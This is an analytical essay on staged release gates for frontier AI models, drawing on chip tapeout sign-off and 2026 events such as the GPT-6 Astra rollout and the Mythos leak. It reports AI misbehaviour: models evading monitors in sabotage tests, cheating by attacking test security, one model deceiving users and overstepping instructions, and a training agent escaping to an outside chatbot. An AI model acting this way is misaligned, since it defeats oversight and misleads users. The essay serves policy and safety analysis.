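Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. Each had to meet security requirements first. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

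### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

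OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described how the company had used the delay. It had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also given both models very hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. Sol, without its safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

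OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that subscribers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first phase was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. On 8 September, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud customers could use the model.

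A five-day head start is short if a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch. OpenAI's main protection was to stage the model's abilities as well, giving the public the model without its full hacking ability. A small group of testers received the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including defence. This arrangement is reasonable, but only for a hosted model.

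### How staging fails

Each stage shows how people behave under that stage's restrictions. Glasswing's partners were defenders with reputations to protect, so Anthropic could learn little about criminals from their good conduct. Monitoring can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this only in such tests, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a month of monitored use with no detected problems is weaker evidence of safety if the model is better at evading the monitors.

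Wider access also makes a leak more likely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's habits. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. In the article, security executive David Lindner called the leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

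The risk of a breach grows quickly with the number of partners. If, hypothetically, 50 partners each give access to 100 people, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one outsider gets in is about 39%. With 200 partners it is about 86%. The Mythos intruders apparently could only use the model, and Anthropic could cut off that access. By contrast, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022. Its makers had begun with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days.

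A rival can also make the wait pointless. Before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2, students had replicated it and one group had released its version, partly to prove that it was possible. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A developer can take this as a reason not to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the argument in Anthropic's safety policy that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less safe. But defenders can repair a lot of software even in six months. When a rival releases a similar model, the developer should recalculate its own marginal risk but leave its fixed limit unchanged.

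Finally, a published schedule becomes a promise. Customers and investors plan around the date, so a developer that finds a problem has to disappoint them to act on it. Even a vague promise can raise doubts about why a model was released. On 22 May, Anthropic said it hoped to release a Mythos-class model "in the near future", once it had much stronger safeguards. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop them, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. The company may well have finished the safeguards that week. But neither announcement had named a test the safeguards must pass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had based the timing on evidence or on its schedule. It is safer to publish the conditions and minimum duration for each step, without a final date.

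### A procedure for one step up

AnySilicon advises chip teams to define success before a trial run and to make a separate, explicit decision about production afterwards. The same applies to a model release. Before a stage opens, the developer writes down which result would justify the next stage and which events would stop the current one. It also tests whether it can withdraw access, for instance by closing a partner's account and checking that the access ends. When the stage's minimum time is over, a named person decides whether to open the next one, and access stays as it is if nobody decides.

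The minimum time should be long enough for defenders to repair what they find, and for the developer to see enough use. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than a share p of users attempt serious misuse, and its monitors catch a share d of such attempts. If it sees none, the number of users it needs is about

n = 3 / (p · d)

If p is one in 10,000 and the monitors are perfect, the formula gives 30,000 users. If the monitors catch only half of the attempts, it gives 60,000. The formula also assumes that the next stage's users will resemble the current ones, which is false when the current ones are vetted defenders.

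The times below are suggestions for a model with serious hacking ability. The clock restarts whenever the developer has to fix a severe problem.

| Step up | Evidence needed | Minimum time | Stop if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From staff to chosen partners | Tests of dangerous abilities; proof that partners can keep outsiders out | 2 weeks of staff use | The model gets out of its test environment | Close partners' accounts |
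| To monitored general access | Safeguards hold against a new team of attackers; partners have fixed most serious flaws | 90 days with partners | An outsider gets in, or a jailbreak has no fix | Return to partners only |
| To hosted fine-tuning | Enough monitored users; the developer's own worst-case fine-tuning | 30 days of general access | A dangerous custom version passes inspection | Switch off custom versions |
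| To white-box access on the developer's machines | Vetted researchers; tests showing that they can't copy the weights | 60 days of fine-tuning | Anyone tries to copy the weights | End the researchers' access |
| To open weights | Every item on the release checklist, including outside attacks on altered copies | 90 days of white-box research | Any severe problem is open before publication | **None** |

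These periods add up to about nine months, so a rival might well catch up before the last one ends. The developer can run some stages at the same time, and a small model far below the danger limit can skip most of them.

Only the last step is irreversible, so the developer has to apply all of that step's stop conditions before the upload. If the developer has a smaller version of the model, it can publish that one first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and see some of what people make from it and how they use it without safeguards before publishing the larger one. The smaller model has to pass the same gate.

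## Who can refuse a release, and who bears the harm

A gate works only if somebody can refuse a release and not be overruled. Chip companies divide this power among several people, most of whom will have to deal with the consequences if they make the wrong decision.

### Who signs a tapeout

Typically, the engineers who lead verification, timing, layout and production testing each sign for their own part of the design, and a senior manager signs for the whole. OpenTitan does something similar for single blocks. By signing, each person confirms that they have seen the results and accept them, so everyone knows whom to ask if the chip fails.

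If the design misses a condition, the team can still proceed with a waiver. The record should give the reason, the stage at which somebody has to look at the problem again, and the name of the person who accepted it. That person shouldn't be the one who asked for the waiver.

The factory also checks the layout against its design rules before making masks, and a customer who wants to keep a violation needs the factory's consent. But this check only protects the manufacturing, so the factory will still make a circuit that computes wrong results if its layout follows the rules.

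The pressure on signers comes mostly from the schedule. The company has booked factory capacity, and customers have planned their own launches around the date. A team that misses the April run on the shared wafers that Europractice sells waits nearly eight months for the next one. If a verification lead refuses to sign the day before, everyone in the company can see the consequences, whereas the bug is still only a possibility. Few signers will lie about a result. They are more likely to give a bug a lower rank, or to mark an item "done" while some issues are still open, as OpenTitan's HMAC team did, perhaps reasonably.

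Settling the criteria a year ahead, as Intel does, is a good defence against this. It also helps if the signer's manager is not the person who promised the date. The signers have their own reason to be careful, because they will spend the following months in the laboratory if the samples don't work. By contrast, a team that has published a model's weights has often moved on to its next model by the time anyone misuses them.

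### Who pays for a wrong decision

The company that approved a faulty design pays most of the cost of a respin. Some customers also bear part of it, such as those who had to add resistors to boards with the RP2350, but they chose the chip and can buy a different one next time.

People harmed by published weights may have had no dealings with the developer. Suppose an attacker uses an altered copy of a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital never agreed to a licence, and it may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if it finds out, open licences commonly disclaim responsibility for what users do.

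In the invented open-weight example, a serious flaw would cost $6 billion, and under the stopping rule the developer should test for about 50 weeks. Suppose the developer would pay only 5% of that cost, or $300 million, in lawsuits and lost business. If it wrongly uses only its own loss as L, the same rule lets it stop after 20 weeks, with a 6.7% chance that the flaw is still there. Its own expected loss is then $20 million, and everyone else's is $380 million.

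Much of the benefit of open weights also goes to other people, so a developer that considers only its own gains and losses may publish too little as well as too early. For a small model with modest abilities, the benefits the developer ignores are probably larger than the harms. The balance shifts as models become more dangerous, which is a reason to apply a strict gate only to the most capable ones.

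Competition adds to the pressure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It therefore wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be. Under shared rules, each company would lose less by being cautious, but the rules alone would not protect outsiders. If the companies all ignore harm to the same people, they could agree on a standard that is too low.

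### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled it because the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

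These two faults are worse together. If someone asks an AI agent to tidy one folder and it also deletes files in another, an honest report gives the user a chance to restore them. If the agent reports that it only tidied the folder, the user may not notice the missing files until the backup has expired.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release over its safety tests, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Anyone reviewing a corrected version should therefore ask for results on tests the developer didn't use while correcting it.

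Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and said governments should set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that people were even debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. But OpenAI had not published enough for outsiders to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

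The cancellation shows that a developer's own gate can stop a finished product a few weeks before its launch. But this refusal was probably easier than most. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and its paying customers would have been the first people harmed by an agent that oversteps its instructions. The company had also been under scrutiny since its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the likely victims were strangers and it had no other model to sell.

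### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider system that such decisions are now part of. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

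| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before it enters the stage | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed systems with no internet connection | Tests of the seals by OpenAI's strongest models, which continue during the stage | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
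| Public release | Customers' data and tools | Further safety tests, automated attacks, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts raised during staff use | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI regards the step from research to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Before that step, it replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved. The start of staff use is a sensible place for a gate. A chip company takes similar care before it powers up its first samples, although faulty samples can't send its source code to outsiders, as a model could.

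It also matters who can stop a model during a stage, as a recent incident shows. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

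Since then, OpenAI has built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That does little if people take two hours to give the order. It probably helps more that monitors now stop the work automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has made that decision in advance, so nobody needs the courage to interrupt an expensive training run on the spot.

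These reviews don't include a separate step for publishing weights. Once the weights are public, a developer can't rely on any of the three main protections at the last stage. It would therefore need another review before an open-weight release, and having passed a review for hosted use should count for little in that review.

### Who can overrule the reviewers

If the people who want to release a model can set a review aside, the review is only advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, reads one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee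 oversees the decision.

The committee may have more power than that suggests. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and has a duty only to the foundation's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has challenged OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The campaign also notes that directors are barred from considering stockholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. These rules are a good answer to the problem of incentives in principle, but a committee that meets occasionally and relies on the company's own reports will find it hard to refuse a release when both the advisory group and the executives want to go ahead.

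Companies can also weaken a gate by reorganising it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers a case for the change, that warnings sent to a central team may be filed without anyone acting on them. Spreading the work may bring it closer to the engineers who can fix a problem, but it may also leave nobody able to add up the risks and refuse a release. A company that does this therefore needs to say whose approval a release now requires.

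Outside assessors can give a board information that doesn't pass through the executives first. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They can see much more than a tester who gets access to a model a week before launch. But their main power is still to publish, and a critical report published after the weights are out would come too late.

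For an open-weight release, the people with the power to refuse should include at least one person from outside the company, and none whose pay depends on the launch date. Executives who want to overrule a refusal should have to ask the board, which should record its reasons before anyone uploads the weights. A small developer may have no effective board. It could ask another organisation to hold one of two keys needed for publication, which costs little and makes it harder to publish in a hurry.

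### Did the irreversible releases meet weaker gates?

One would expect the strictest gates where a mistake is hardest to undo. The record is mixed.

| Model | Access | What the public could read about its safety tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Open weights | No toxicity test, though Microsoft required one | Withdrawn within hours, but still in use |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Open weights | A study of altered copies, with scores | Released |
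| Inkling (2026) | Open weights | A summary of internal and outside tests, including altered copies, without scores | Released |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Open weights | British and American tests of its hacking ability, four days before the weights | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Hosted | Results on jailbreaks and cheating, two days before launch | Released in phases |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Hosted | General reasons for its failure, without scores | Cancelled |

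The gate for an open-weight release doesn't have to be weak. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by attacking its own weights as a well-funded criminal might, which was a more relevant test than any of the hosted models in the table would have needed. Inkling's developer did a milder version of this test.

Kimi K3 is the more worrying case, since it was the most capable open-weight model of its time. The two governments' tests were useful, but they covered hacking, not biological weapons. Four days is also too short for defenders to do much with the results. More importantly, neither institute had any authority over Moonshot, a company in Beijing. They could publish a warning but could not refuse the release, so their assessment wasn't a gate by the definition used here.

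In the table, the strength of the gate seems to have depended mainly on who the developer was, and hardly at all on whether the developer could undo the release. But six models are too few to establish a rule, and companies don't publish everything they test.

The American government's practice is harder to defend. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw a hosted model that the company could have corrected within days. Yet *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American companies' open-weight models would be exempt from the government's review of new frontier models. Open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones by some months, so the government may already have examined a model with similar abilities, which could justify the exemption. But that earlier review would have covered a hosted model, whose provider can monitor its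 users and block them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't exempt them from the duty to reduce risk.

### Whether governments should require a gate

K3 set off a public dispute about this in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model unsettled American companies by nearly matching their best models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers.

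Microsoft organised a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI joined after first holding back. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

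Hugging Face's experience in July supports them. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered its investigation. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

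Critics of the letter can reply that attackers receive the same weights and that nobody can take them back. The signatories answer that a large community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is convincing about finding weaknesses but less so about fixing them, because a new safeguard protects only the copies whose owners install it. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for instance, sells processors that people use to run open models.

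Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a different position in an Anthropic statement. He rejects a ban on open weights, partly because it would bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to plan attacks. He wants compulsory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

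Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replies that shielding American companies from competition has never been the aim, and the exemption for weaker models gives his claim some support. Compulsory tests would still put Anthropic's open-weight competitors at a disadvantage, because the provider of a hosted model that fails can add a classifier and try again, while an open-weight developer has no such easy remedy. That disadvantage follows from how the models work and would exist whoever proposed the tests.

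A harder objection is that American tests don't bind foreign developers. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too. This is plausible but so far only a hope. Until it happens, a national gate can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only when the country's own developers are ahead.

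Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, would rarely allow a government to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he argues that whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. Model developers would answer for testing and release, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for what the model may access, and users for deliberate misuse. Car regulation works similarly, with separate rules for manufacturers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol.

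Buytaert wants a government to have clear evidence on two points before it blocks a release. The first is that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than closed models and other tools already make it. The second is that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move the same access to another country or website.

Buytaert recognises that irreversibility is the best argument against this position, since people could permanently lose meaningful control once a very dangerous model is released. The two-part test addresses this by permitting a block in exactly that case. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but expected one to be eventually.

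Both parts of the test have weaknesses. Layers of responsibility work well for ordinary products, where a company decides what the model can access. But an attacker who runs the weights at home is both the product builder and the user, so the later layers offer no protection. The second part lets each developer justify a release by pointing to another developer, as the marginal-risk standard does. If the government has to produce clear evidence, a model that nobody has tested properly will pass because that evidence doesn't exist.

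Buytaert's test needs something like Amodei's, because a government can't know whether a model makes catastrophe much easier unless someone has removed its refusals and measured what it can do. The two disagree more about who carries the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive than about bans. For most models, it seems right to put that burden on the government. For a model that scores close to the limit in biology, the developer should carry it, because the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision.

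### Where export controls can still act

A government can use export controls without passing a new law, and Fable 5 showed how quickly it can use them against a hosted model. But they are poorly suited to published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered some closed model weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule broadly exempted weights anyone could download. The Commerce Department later announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

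Just Security argues that removing the exception would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would effectively end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they are public, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a government can count and inspect processors but not copies of a file. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power from controlled chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Previously, a developer that couldn't buy such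 chips might have rented them abroad.

This answers the objection about copies because it takes effect before the weights exist. But it slows harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it doesn't affect models already published. It can delay the next K3 without ensuring that anyone tests it.

### The European power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more explicit powers over a release. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

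The Act also treats open models more sensibly than the reported American exemption does. It exempts their developers from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk" under the Act. Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find, whether or not they publish the weights.

It is less clear what a recall would mean for weights that people have copied. The Act defines recall for AI systems, the products built around a model, as any measure aimed at getting them returned, taking them out of service or disabling them. "Aimed at" suggests that a provider has to make a serious effort but doesn't have to succeed. For published weights, this might include closing the download page, asking hosting sites to delete identical files, and telling known business users to stop using the weights. Sites could recognise exact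 copies by their digital fingerprints, but even a small change to the weights produces a new fingerprint.

Companies that run the model for European customers would probably obey a recall order, but someone with a copy on a hard drive would not, and that may be the person the Commission is worried about. The order would therefore have much the same effect as a thorough withdrawal, taking the model off the market but leaving private copies in place.

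The power to restrict a model would be far more useful before its weights are published. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval first, so the outcome depends largely on whether the Commission has time to act. If a developer hosts a model before publishing the weights, regulators can examine it while a restriction would still work. K3's eleven days of hosting would have been a short time for this. Regulators who want to be able to restrict open-weight models effectively should ask for ninety days of hosting before publication, or at least for notice of the publication date.

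### American reviews and outside auditors

The United States has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Besides forcing Fable 5 offline, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

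Hess reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. This is a serious fault in a gate because a developer can't prepare for conditions it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether a release was refused because the model is dangerous or because the company is unpopular.

A formal licence for weights might also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts have long been suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In other areas of publishing, such protections have meant clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a court. These would improve a release gate even if no court required them.

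The newest check is an outside audit. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Several of these companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published model weights, so the audits could cover open releases as well as hosted ones, but Moonshot is not among the six.

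Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so for the first few weeks the auditors will have no common standard to audit against. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The same arrangement works tolerably in financial accounting because auditors can lose their licence and investors can sue them, but AI auditors don't yet face either threat.

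An auditor can find that a company skipped a test or loosened a limit, but it also can't refuse a release unless the company or a law gives it that power. For hosted models, a critical audit may still be enough, since the company can correct the problem the following month. For open weights, the audit has to be finished before publication, and the company has to be required to wait for it.
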